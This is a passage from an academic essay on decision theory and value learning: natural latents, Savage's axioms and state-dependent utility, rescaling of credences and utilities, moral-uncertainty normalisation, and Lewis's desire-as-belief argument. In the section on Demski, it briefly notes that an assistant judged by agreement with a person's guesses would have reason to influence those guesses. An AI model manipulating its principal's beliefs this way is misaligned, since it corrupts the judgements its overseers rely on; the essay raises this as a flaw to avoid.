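If nothing in the world corresponds to the variable, the result depends on what the designer included in the ontological model. If the model has a "no ghosts" state, the agent can discover that there are none and carry on. Otherwise, under every hypothesis, the agent has to interpret every situation as containing happy or unhappy ghosts. It can't conclude that its ontology is mistaken, and it will keep using candles according to whichever interpretation its prior favours.

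### Variables that any adequate model contains

Neither proposal explains why two independent minds should ever have matching variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which they must. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models with different latent variables but assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latent variable also explains everything that connects the two quantities. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Given the value λ of the latent variable Λ, the quantities are independent:

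P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

The other condition is *redundancy*. Either quantity alone is enough to work out the latent variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to estimate it precisely, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about that of the other.

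Their main theorem says that Alice can be sure of recovering her variable from Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The proof is short in the exact case. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So the value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so she must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from X₂ alone.

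The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing the second batch leaves her with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

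On this account, the temperature in De Blanc's goal can be recovered from the quantum model, even if that model never mentions atoms, provided that it matches the classical model on two portions of the gas and accounts for what connects them. Whether depression can be recovered depends on the number of symptoms. In the three-symptom model, a single symptom leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient is depressed, which is far from redundancy. With fifty symptoms of the same kind, one could divide them into two groups of 25 and call a patient depressed if she has most of the symptoms in a group. With either group, this method would be wrong less than once in 2,000 cases. Depression is then very nearly a natural latent, and an assistant that sees only linked symptoms can still recover it.

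Wentworth and Lorell do not claim that every variable is like this. An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two quantities are otherwise unrelated. Even where one exists, the theorem shows that a translation is possible without giving the translation, so two speakers still have to find out which natural latent a word refers to.

The sponsor also can't meet this condition. It requires two separate observations that each determine whether the names are there, and after the launch she has none. The guarantee therefore covers goals that are easy to learn about, but not the ones that prompted the discussion. The plaque can still be located in some models. The brother's model, for example, contains the same variable as hers, and they understand each other. But she can't count on finding the variable in every model that predicts what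 she will see.

Recent work on the theory makes this limit clearer. Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker, *stochastic* kind of natural latent. X₁ and X₂ need not determine the variable, but once one of them is known, the other adds nothing about it. In the post that presents *Natural Latents*, they say that this kind gives much less satisfying guarantees, partly because a stochastic natural latent remains one when random noise is attached to it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate latent of the stricter kind exists too. One step turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. If the result holds, it will make natural latents easier to find in data, but it won't help the sponsor. The theory treats a fact that is independent of everything observable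 as noise, which the stricter latent leaves out, and the condition of her plaque may be such a fact.

A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, called condensation, allows many latent variables and sorts them by which observations they help to explain. *A summary of condensation* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. In the ideal case, two such models agree on each variable taken together with the broader variables above it. In less ideal cases, the match is looser. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes a random walk that two modellers divide into intervals at different points. Their variables don't correspond one to one, but a few of one modeller's variables are nearly enough to determine each of the other's. That may be all an assistant needs, since it could calculate with "depression" if a handful of its own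 variables determined it. Eisenstat is still looking for conditions that cover such cases but are strict enough to prove something useful.

Both theories assume that the agents already agree about some variables. In the strategy that *Condensation and relevance* describes, agents who agree on something like the readings of scientific instruments will, under further assumptions, also share abstract concepts. Agreement about thermometer readings is a modest assumption, but when a son hides his feelings perfectly, the observations everyone agrees on don't settle whether he is happy.

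### Relying on a model one does not share

Demski doubts that translation is the right aim. There may be no good translation between two models, and he would like an assistant to recognise this instead of settling for the least bad one. He starts from the perspective of the person who wants help. She can't follow the assistant's model, but she can have beliefs about the assistant, including how well its estimates track what she cares about.

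The sponsor, for example, might believe that the engineer says "there" with probability 0.95 when the names are there and 0.05 when they are missing. If her credence that they are there starts at 0.5, hearing "there" raises it to 0.95, and the commission is then worth 9.5 to her. She doesn't need a map from microscopic pits to names, or even to know that the engineer thinks in terms of pits.

Demski's criterion is that she expects the engineer's estimates to correlate with the truth, not with her own estimates. If the criterion were agreement with her own estimates, an assistant could meet it perfectly by repeating her guesses, which would be useless, and an assistant that could influence her guesses would have a reason to do so. Demski's criterion also lets her trust someone else's judgement above her own. Demski describes a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology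 and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to say who is depressed and how badly, even if the theory had no single variable called depression.

He therefore proposes that an artificial assistant should pursue people's values using models that, according to those people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. This assumes that the valuer has sensible beliefs about who is reliable. If she doesn't, a confident fraud could satisfy the criterion as easily as the psychiatrist. It also assumes that she has some idea of what the engineer would be right or wrong about. If the engineer says "there" whenever the plaque has ordinary letters or coded pits, the report is always true on the sponsor's first map, but on the second it is true only 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, of the time. The sponsor can't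 judge the engineer's reliability without a view on whether coded pits count.

She could defer to the engineer on that question too. People defer in this way to the psychiatrist, whose successful treatments are a reason to adopt the new theory's account of what depression is. The engineer has no comparable record on what the sponsor's commission was for. Demski accepts that such standards are partly up to the valuer, because a hidden variable may not exist independently of her model. If it doesn't, then on this view nothing else determines what would make an estimate of it more accurate.

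On this proposal, the woman with the candle may find that no model she trusts tracks the moods of ghosts. Her friend would then have no instructions to follow and could tell her so. Or she may trust her friend's model enough to accept that there are no ghosts. Demski's criterion would then leave her to decide what, if anything, the candle was for.

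## Whether choices can separate credences from utilities

Someone who wants to act for the sponsor, or for the woman with the candle, may have to infer her beliefs and desires from her choices. Savage's theorem derives both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, but it relies on an assumption about utility that fails once the states specify which utility hypothesis is correct.

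### How bets reveal a credence

Suppose an observer wants to know how confident the sailor is that her boat is seaworthy. He lets her choose between receiving a case of wine if the boat is seaworthy and receiving it if a coin lands heads. If she picks the boat, he concludes that she thinks seaworthiness more probable than heads.

To put a number on her credence, he can use ten tosses of the coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. If she doesn't mind which sequence she bets on, she must think them equally probable. He then looks for how many sequences would make her indifferent between winning the wine if any of them comes up and winning it if the boat is seaworthy. If the number is 512, her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5.

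Savage's axioms ensure that comparisons of this kind are consistent with one another. As Gaifman and Liu summarise the theory in *Context-dependent Utilities*, it represents preferences between acts by expected utility, with unique probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

The observer's inference works only if the wine is worth as much to the sailor when the boat leaks as when it is sound. Savage tries to secure this with two axioms, P3 and P4. P3 requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it given any event she considers possible. P4 requires that the size or kind of the prize never changes which of two events she would rather bet on. Neither axiom requires a prize to be worth the same amount in every state.

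In a letter to Savage in 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have an operation that half of patients survive. The man loves her, and money will mean much less to him if she dies. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 for him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. A bet that pays $100 if she survives then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A bet that pays $100 on an unrelated event with probability c has an expected utility of c × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625c, because she may have died by the time he collects. He is indifferent between the bets when c is 0.8.

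An observer who uses Savage's method will conclude that the man is 80% sure his wife will live, although he is only 50% sure. His preferences satisfy P3, because he prefers more money to less whether or not she survives. They also satisfy P4 if her death would reduce the value of every prize to him by three quarters.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) adapts a similar example from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between winning $100 if E happens and winning $100 if it doesn't, so a bookmaker who deals in dollars infers that her credence in E is 1/2. A bookmaker who deals in euros finds that she is indifferent between winning 100 euros if E happens and winning 50 euros if it doesn't. If her utility is proportional to money, he infers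 a credence of 1/3. Each bookmaker assumes that his own currency is worth the same to her whether or not E happens, and her choices are consistent with either assumption.

The economist Edi Karni describes state-independent utility as a convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* draws the stronger conclusion that it is impossible to test whether Savage's probabilities represent a person's beliefs, even if those beliefs are psychologically real and have the form of a probability measure.

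The husband at least satisfies Savage's axioms, but the sponsor violates P3 once her states include the utility hypothesis. Given θ1, she prefers a plaque with the names and no ceremony to a ceremony with no names, and given θ2 she prefers the opposite. She could restore both P3 and Joyce's rule by including the hypothesis in the outcomes. But Savage also requires that each outcome have a constant act, which produces it in every state, and no act can produce "a ceremony, where ceremonies are what matters" in a state where they don't matter. Gaifman and Liu propose a way around this problem, but even if the sponsor can avoid it, a more general ambiguity remains.

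### The rescaling proof

Let p(s) be an agent's credence in state s, and let u(x, s) be the utility of outcome x in that state. The expected utility of an act f, which yields the outcome f(s) in state s, is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s)

Choose any positive number c(s) for each state. Multiply each credence by c(s), and divide the results by their sum, K = Σ p(s) · c(s), so that they add up to 1. Then divide the utilities in each state by the same c(s):

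q(s) = p(s) · c(s) ÷ K

v(x, s) = u(x, s) ÷ c(s)

When q multiplies v, the factor c(s) cancels in every state, and the new expected utility is

Σ q(s) · v(f(s), s) = (1 ÷ K) · Σ p(s) · u(f(s), s) = EU(f) ÷ K

Since K is positive and the same for every act, the ranking of acts is unchanged. An agent with credences q and utilities v therefore makes the same choices as an agent with p and u.

The sponsor starts with a credence of 0.6 in θ1 and values a ceremony at 6 under θ2. Let c be 1 in the θ1 states and 1/2 in the θ2 states. The new credences are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.2, so her credence in θ1 becomes 0.75, and a ceremony is now worth 12 under θ2. Each of the two contractors was worth 5.4 and is now worth 6.75. The value of every other contractor is also multiplied by 1.25, since one who etches the names with probability a and holds a ceremony with probability b is worth 6a + 2.4b on the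 first description and 7.5a + 3b on the second.

The sponsor's choices therefore reveal only the ratio of two products: her credence in θ1 times the value of the names if θ1 is correct, and her credence in θ2 times the value of a ceremony if θ2 is correct. Here the ratio is 2.5 to 1. A credence of 0.5 with a ceremony worth 4 would also fit this ratio.

If both descriptions use the same likelihoods, further evidence would not show which is right. Bayes' rule multiplies p(s) and q(s) by the same likelihood, so they still differ by the factor c(s), and the two descriptions still lead to the same choices. A friend who made the sponsor's choices for her using 0.75 and 12 would serve her just as well as one who used 0.6 and 6, even if both friends later read the aunt's diary.

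The two sponsors who hired different contractors might not disagree about θ1. The second had a credence of 0.7 in θ1, so she favoured the names by 7 to 1.8. She would choose exactly the same way if her credence were 0.5, like the first sponsor's, and she thought a ceremony would be worth about 2.6 if θ2 were correct. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) makes the general point that one can assign the same prior to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently they behave.

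Baccelli adds that we can't even tell from an agent's choices which states she considers possible. A state with a credence of zero contributes nothing to the comparison between acts, and neither does a state in which every outcome has the same utility. Suppose a third hypothesis is that nothing matters. A sponsor who gives it no credence will hire the same contractor as one who gives it 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 between θ1 and θ2 in the same ratio as the first sponsor does.

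Choices can still reveal how utilities compare within a state, because rescaling multiplies all the differences in that state by the same positive factor. This doesn't change which outcome is better there or whether one difference is twice as large as another. So if the sponsor has some credence in θ1, an observer can learn from her choices what she would want if θ1 were correct, without learning how likely she thinks θ1 is.

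### The common scale in moral uncertainty

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty also face this ambiguity, but they usually take a person's credences in moral theories as given and ask how to compare what is at stake on each theory. Suppose someone deciding whether to keep a promise has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which promises matter most and 0.4 in one on which welfare does. To maximise expected moral value, she needs to know how bad breaking the promise is on the first theory compared with keeping it on the second, and she can't learn this from either theory.

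One way to get a scale is to normalise the theories. In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed an equal-range rule, which treats the gap between the best and worst options in any given choice as equal on every theory. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have instead defended an equal-variance rule, which equalises how widely each theory's values spread around their average. They argue that this gives the theories equal influence.

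The rules change how large the sponsor's credence in θ1 must be before she should hire H instead of S. H is better by 4 under θ1 and S is better by 6 under θ2, so with the original numbers she should hire H when her credence is above 0.6. If these are the only two contractors, both rules make the differences equal, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. Adding other contractors changes this result.

| Contractors available | Threshold with equal range | Threshold with equal variance |
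|---|---|---|
| H and S | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H, S and one who would do nothing | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| H, S and two who etch the names with probability 0.7 and hold no ceremony | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Nobody would hire any of the extra contractors, since H is at least as good as each of them under both hypotheses. Yet a sponsor with a credence of 0.6 should hire H if only H and S are available, but S if a contractor who would do nothing is also available. Adding that contractor increases the range of values under θ1 from 4 to 9 but leaves the range under θ2 at 6, so the difference between H and S under θ1 counts for less.

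The sponsor can avoid this by normalising once over every option she might ever face, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do. But the variance then depends on the weight given to each option, which someone has to choose. An equal-range rule doesn't need weights, but it fails for a theory with no best or worst possible outcome. Both rules also exclude a kind of uncertainty that seems coherent, where the sponsor might wonder whether the names are worth 10 or 20 on a scale she uses for everything else. If she treats these as two hypotheses about the names alone, normalising them removes the difference she was wondering about.

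Another approach is to find something that has the same value on every hypothesis. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, report that the economist Schenone identified beliefs by assuming that money does. Suppose each $1,000 is worth 1 under both θ1 and θ2, while a ceremony is worth 0 under θ1 and 6 under θ2. A sponsor with a credence of 0.6 in θ1 should pay up to $2,400 for the ceremony, because its expected utility is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Working backwards from the $2,400, an observer would get 0.6.

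The inference depends on the assumption that money matters equally under θ1 and θ2. Suppose her credence in θ1 is 0.75, a ceremony is worth 12 under θ2, and $1,000 is worth 1 under θ1 but 2 under θ2. A ceremony then has an expected utility of 3 and $1,000 has an expected utility of 1.25, so she will still pay $2,400. The assumption may be reasonable when the uncertainty is about which dish a diner will turn out to like, but when it is about two moral theories, the assumption is itself a claim about their common scale.

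Normalisation rules therefore need a justification that choices can't supply. A sponsor with a credence of 0.55 who uses equal ranges for H and S makes the same choices between gambles on them as a sponsor with a credence of about 0.65 who uses the original 10 and 6. Fairness between hypotheses may be a good reason to prefer one scale, but it concerns how to decide. A sponsor who thinks θ1 concerns something far more important than θ2 has no obligation to be fair to θ2.

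### Tastes inferred from menus

Economists have a way to infer hidden tastes without listing the states in advance. In 1979, David Kreps considered choices between menus, where a person picks a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who knows she will want steak has no reason to prefer a restaurant with steak and salad to one with steak only. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both to either alternative, she must be unsure what she will want. Kreps proved that, under fairly weak conditions, such a person acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes, and valued a menu x by adding up the best she could do with it under each taste:

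V(x) = Σ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the items b in x and the sum is over the tastes s

This comes close to redescription, since each state is now a possible set of preferences. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) motivate such states by noting that a person who can't list everything that might happen can still have a view about how well she might do. They look for preferences that would justify attributing such a view to her, as Savage did for credences, rather than assuming that she has one.

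Kreps's method doesn't determine a unique list of tastes. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a person choosing among menus drawn from three items prefers longer menus, and two different lists of tastes can each explain her preferences.

| Item | List A: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 | List B: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
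| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On both lists, any menu of two items totals 5 and the full menu totals 6. A single item totals 4 on list A and 3 on list B, so both lists rank the menus the same way. But every taste on list A has a tie for second place, while no taste on list B has any ties.

Dekel and colleagues distinguish the lists by allowing lotteries on the menu. One menu offers fish or a coin toss between lamb and pasta. On list A, adding a coin toss between fish and lamb leaves the menu's value at 5. On list B, it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because with the second taste she gets 1.5 from the new lottery and only 1 from anything else. Dekel and colleagues prove that if each future taste obeys expected utility theory, preferences over menus of lotteries determine the list of tastes essentially uniquely. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later corrected the original paper by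 strengthening the axioms for two of its three representations.

Even a unique list doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose a diner expects to want either steak or salad and is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only salad. She may think the two tastes are equally likely and equally strong. Or she may think she will probably want steak, but that if she wants salad, she will want it much more than she would have wanted steak. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of menu choice can't separate tastes from beliefs, because her indifference fits both views. His model adds observable states, such as the weather, and lets the choice of menu depend on them.

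Ahn and Sarver add data on what the diner later orders. If she orders salad on 20% of the days when both dishes are available, and steak on the rest, they set her probability of wanting salad at 0.2. Her indifference between the two restaurants then implies that salad matters four times as much on a salad day as steak does on a steak day, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. They prove that the combined data determine a single probability for each taste and a common scale for the utilities.

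They do this under two conditions that link the stages. If adding an item makes a menu more attractive, the person must sometimes choose that item. And if she sometimes chooses an item other than to break a tie, adding it must make the menu more attractive. Together these conditions require her to expect exactly the tastes she turns out to have. If only the first condition holds, she may have overlooked some tastes. Her orders will still reveal how often those tastes occur, but no choice of menu reveals how much is at stake when they do.

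Neither condition tests whether she expects each taste with the right probability. Suppose the diner believes that she will want salad half the time and that both tastes are equally strong, but she later orders salad on only 20% of days. She is still indifferent between the restaurants, so Ahn and Sarver's method assigns her a probability of 0.2 and a stronger taste for salad. Their proof relies on being able to adjust utilities in this way, because it takes the probabilities from the later choices and rescales the utilities to fit the menu choices. They call this a normalisation, and argue that observed choices are a better basis for one than an arbitrary assumption that utility is constant. That is fair, but the method identifies the diner's beliefs only if she predicts her own choices accurately.

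The method also needs a later stage at which the taste takes effect, as when the diner sits down one evening and wants salad. Under the sponsor's hypotheses, there may never be a time when θ1 determines her choices, so there may be no later choices to count.

### Events the agent can influence

The economist Jacques Drèze found another source of information in 1961. If an agent can influence which state comes about, her choices may reveal more than Savage's do. The rescaled credences must add up to 1 for every act, so K must be the same whichever act she chooses. Take the condition of the plaque on its own, with a factor c₁ for "names there" and c₂ for "names missing". H etches the names with probability 0.9 and S with probability 0.5, so the factors have to satisfy

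0.9c₁ + 0.1c₂ = 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂

This is true only if c₁ = c₂, in which case the rescaling changes nothing. Baccelli proves more generally that choices identify the credences if the agent can shift the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are states. The proof assumes that the utility of a result doesn't depend on which act produced it.

The sponsor's influence over the plaque doesn't help with θ. If the factors are c₁ for θ1 and c₂ for θ2, then K is pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂ for every contractor, because the choice of contractor doesn't affect which hypothesis is correct. So her choices can separate her credence in the names from how much she values them, but they can't separate her credence in θ1 from the stakes. Redescription treats these two kinds of uncertainty alike, even though they differ in this way. But the difference comes from what she can influence, so the same problem arises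 for observable facts she can't influence, such as the orbit of Mars.

Many economists concluded that an agent's beliefs can be identified from her choices only if she can influence the state. Baccelli argues that some cautious agents are an exception. Suppose a sponsor thinks only that p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and judges each contractor using the p in that range that gives that contractor the lowest value. H is then worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and S is worth 6 − 0.7 = 5.3. Since she uses different probabilities for different acts, the constraint on K applies again and rules out any rescaling between θ1 and θ2. But she no longer maximises expected utility. Baccelli also warns that a set of probabilities inferred this way may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs. If an agent does maximise expected utility and can't influence the state, her choices can't resolve the ambiguity.

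### When the agent may be irrational

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows what rule the agent follows. Without that knowledge, he can't even be sure how she ranks outcomes. The user who picks diamonds 90% of the time could want diamonds, or could want rocks and usually pick the wrong thing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one.

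Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function, which represents its values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour given the right planner. They then ask whether the observer could choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair.

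Any pair that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, so a description of the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a description of the simplest pair. In the other direction, a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into any of these pairs:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with a penalty for doing exactly what the agent does
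- a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere

The description of each of these pairs is therefore at most a fixed length longer than that of the simplest pair. If the sponsor hires H, she may want what H provides, she may be perversely avoiding what she wants, or she may want nothing and be acting out of habit. The correct account, which states her values and biases separately, is likely to be longer than any of these three because it contains information that her behaviour doesn't.

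The fixed length depends on the programming language and could be large, so in practice a search for simple explanations might still favour a sensible one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, which he can't get from the behaviour itself. People evidently have such assumptions, since they often work out what others want. They know, for example, that someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win.

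This problem is distinct from rescaling. An observer who knew that the sponsor was perfectly rational would still not know whether her credence was 0.6 or 0.75, but he would know that she preferred a plaque with the names under θ1. If he didn't know whether she was rational, he couldn't be sure of that preference either.

### What the agent knows about herself

A defender of redescription can reply that these are problems for observers. The sponsor can know her credences by introspection, without inferring them from her own behaviour. Aumann's husband knows that half of patients survive the operation and that he is no more hopeful than that. If he says so, his listener has good reason to prefer 0.5 to the 0.8 that Savage's method produces.

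Some decision theorists accept that choices alone can't separate credences from utilities. Baccelli describes an introspective tradition that includes Jeffrey and Joyce, and quotes Robert Nau's view that true probability makes sense only as a primitive that people report verbally. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler try to stay closer to choices. They allow utility to depend on the event, accept that the probabilities are then not unique, and offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one set. That reason would settle which probabilities an economist should use, but it wouldn't show that they match what the person believes.

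The reply is convincing in the husband's case, because he can check his introspection against hospital records. It also reveals that the objection assumes only choices could make a description correct. The rescaling proof shows that two descriptions fit the same choices, but without that assumption it doesn't follow that neither is correct. Constructivists about utility may accept the assumption, but realists needn't.

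But the sponsor has to learn more from introspection than the husband does. Even if she is sure that her credence in θ1 is 0.6, she can't yet choose a contractor, because H is better if a ceremony would be worth 5 under θ2 and S is better if it would be worth 7. She also has to know how important a ceremony is, if ceremonies matter, compared with how important the names are, if names matter. She faces this common-scale problem in her own deliberation, even if no one is observing her choices.

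She could calibrate the scale with an easier choice. If her credence in θ1 is 0.6, and it is obvious to her that she would give up a ceremony for a 40% chance of the names but for nothing less, then 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 must equal 0.4 times the value of a ceremony, so a ceremony is worth 6. She can then use that number in harder cases. This is sensible, and people do something similar when they compare unfamiliar goods. But it works only if she can be confident about the easy choice without already having the scale, and if she can tell her credence apart from the stakes. She may not be able to tell whether a strong pull towards the names comes from thinking that θ1 is probably correct or from thinking that the names would matter enormously if it were.

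An assistant that combines a sponsor's introspective reports with her choices can also go wrong. Suppose the second sponsor has a credence of 0.7 and a ceremony is worth 6 to her. She values H at 6.3 and S at 5.3, so she prefers H. From her past choices, the assistant adopts an equivalent description, with a credence of about 0.82 and a ceremony worth 12, which fits all those choices and correctly predicts that she will hire H. The assistant then asks for her credence, and she truthfully answers 0.7. If it replaces 0.82 with 0.7 but keeps the 12, H is worth 6.3 and S is worth 7.1, so it hires S. To avoid this error, the assistant had to rescale the utilities when it changed the credence.

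## Whether a claim about value can be treated as a proposition like any other

The second sponsor could tell the assistant that her credence in θ1 was 0.7 only if "θ1 is correct" is something a person can believe to a degree. Redescription assumes that it is, and treats the claim as a proposition that is true in some states and false in others, like "the names are on the plaque". Philosophers who follow David Hume have reason to doubt this, because they hold that beliefs and desires are separate states of mind and that no belief about what is good can rationally require a person to desire it. David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued in 1988 that decision theory rules out one tight connection between belief and desire.

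### Lewis's theorem

Lewis gave a simpler version of the argument in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999). He sums up Hume's picture by saying that our actions serve our values according to our credences, and he attaches both values and credences to propositions. His opponent thinks that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let V(A) be the desirability of a proposition A, meaning how much she would welcome the news that A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Å be the proposition that A is good. The opponent's thesis, which Lewis calls desire-as-belief, is then

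V(A) = P(Å)

Hájek and Pettit (2004) stress in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Å must be the same proposition whatever the person's credences are. The thesis must also still hold after she learns something. When she learns, she conditionalises, meaning her new credence in any claim is her old credence in it given what she has learned. The conflict arises in three steps.

1. After she learns A, the thesis requires her new desirability for A, written V_A(A), to equal P(Å | A).
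2. Learning that A is true should not change how desirable A is, so V_A(A) = V(A). This assumption is called Invariance.
3. Together with the original thesis, these give P(Å) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P(Å | A).

So A and Å have to be independent, and they have to stay independent whatever she learns. Conditionalising can easily make them dependent.

Suppose again that the sponsor is carrying out her aunt's wishes. A is "the names are on the plaque" and Å is "the aunt wanted them there". The sponsor gives each a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. The aunt's executor, who knows whether each is true, has promised to tell the sponsor to stop worrying if the names are missing and the aunt never wanted them. He says nothing, so the sponsor concludes that at least one of A and Å is true.

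| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Names there, aunt wanted them | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names there, aunt did not want them | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names missing, aunt wanted them | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Names missing, aunt did not want them | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence in Å has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Her credence in Å given A is 1/3 ÷ 2/3, which is still 1/2. The thesis and Invariance now require the desirability of A to be both 2/3 and 1/2. The executor's silence made Å more probable by eliminating a case in which it was false. But the names were missing in that case, so his silence is no evidence about what the aunt wanted, supposing they are there.

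Requiring only that desire and belief be close would not help. If A and Å each start with a probability of 0.1, the same silence raises the credence in Å to about 0.53 and leaves the credence in Å given A at 0.1. Other news separates the two numbers while lowering both. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) gives a version in which the person learns that A and Å are not both true. With the original numbers, her credence in Å falls to 1/3, but her credence in Å given A falls to 0.

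### Desirability on the supposition that A is true

Lewis's argument threatens a particular equation between desires and beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are about anything peculiar. It doesn't show that claims about value can't be propositions. If it did, redescription would fail at its first step. In the aunt's case, the conflict arose even though whether she wanted the names is an ordinary biographical fact. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) make the same point in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* about readings of "A is good" that concern only a person's own desires. Lewis's argument, if it works, counts equally against the claim that a rational person wants A to the degree that she expects A to satisfy her.

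Redescription uses a different equation. In the construction on pairs, the value of an act is a sum weighted by p(w, θ | a), the credence in each pair given the act. For a proposition that is either good or not, this becomes

V(A) = P(Å | A)

The desirability of the names is therefore 1/2 both before and after the executor's silence. Invariance also holds, because supposing A after learning A changes nothing. Lewis split his opponent's thesis into this conditional equation and the claim that A and Å are independent. Hájek and Pettit report that he blamed the trouble on the independence claim. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, had already defended the conditional version.

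The news that the names were there all along is worth only 1/2, because it rules out the case in which they were missing and wanted. The answer 2/3 may still seem better, since the sponsor is now two-thirds sure that her aunt wanted the names, but 2/3 is the value of a different proposition. If the spacecraft were still on the ground, the sponsor could send a technician to add the names if they were missing. Sending him would be worth 2/3, because the names would certainly be there after his visit and the aunt wanted them in two of the three remaining cases. The conditional equation gives both results, since supposing that "I send the technician" is true is different from supposing that "the names were already there" is true.

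This also makes sense of the suggestion in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* that Lewis's opponent could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than what it would be evidence for. If "the desirability of the names" means the value of causing them to be there, it is 2/3, as the original thesis required. Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choices, but Hájek and Pettit explain that he wanted a measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, and winning a million dollars is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to win it.

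So far, everything has been either good or not good, which is too crude for the sponsor. If she were certain that the names are worth 10 and a ceremony 6, she would be certain that both are good, and either equation would have her want them equally. Stefánsson and Bradley reject every version of desire-as-belief that allows only two levels of goodness. The natural repair is for desire to match expected goodness:

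V(A) = Σ g · P(the goodness of A is g | A), summed over the levels g

If the sponsor hires H, this sum is 9p, as it was in the construction on pairs. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person's desires match expected goodness, that this is consistent with decision theory, and that followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept it. If he is right, the sponsor can use redescription to calculate without deciding whether beliefs can motivate anyone.

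### What the other replies give up

Price's version drops the claim that desire follows unconditional belief. This doesn't affect redescription, because the construction never used that claim. Other replies to Lewis keep more of the original thesis but have other drawbacks.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If B is any proposition, "B or not B" is certain already, and its desirability is

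V(B or not B) = P(B) · V(B) + P(not B) · V(not B)

Jeffrey sets the desirability of a certainty at zero, since a certainty is no news. Suppose that having the names on the plaque is worth 10 more to the sponsor than not having them. If her credence that they are there is 0.5, learning that they are there is worth 5 and learning that they are not is worth −5. If her credence is 0.9, the values are 1 and −9. The desirability of the names being there therefore depends on how probable she thinks it is, and approaches zero as she approaches certainty.

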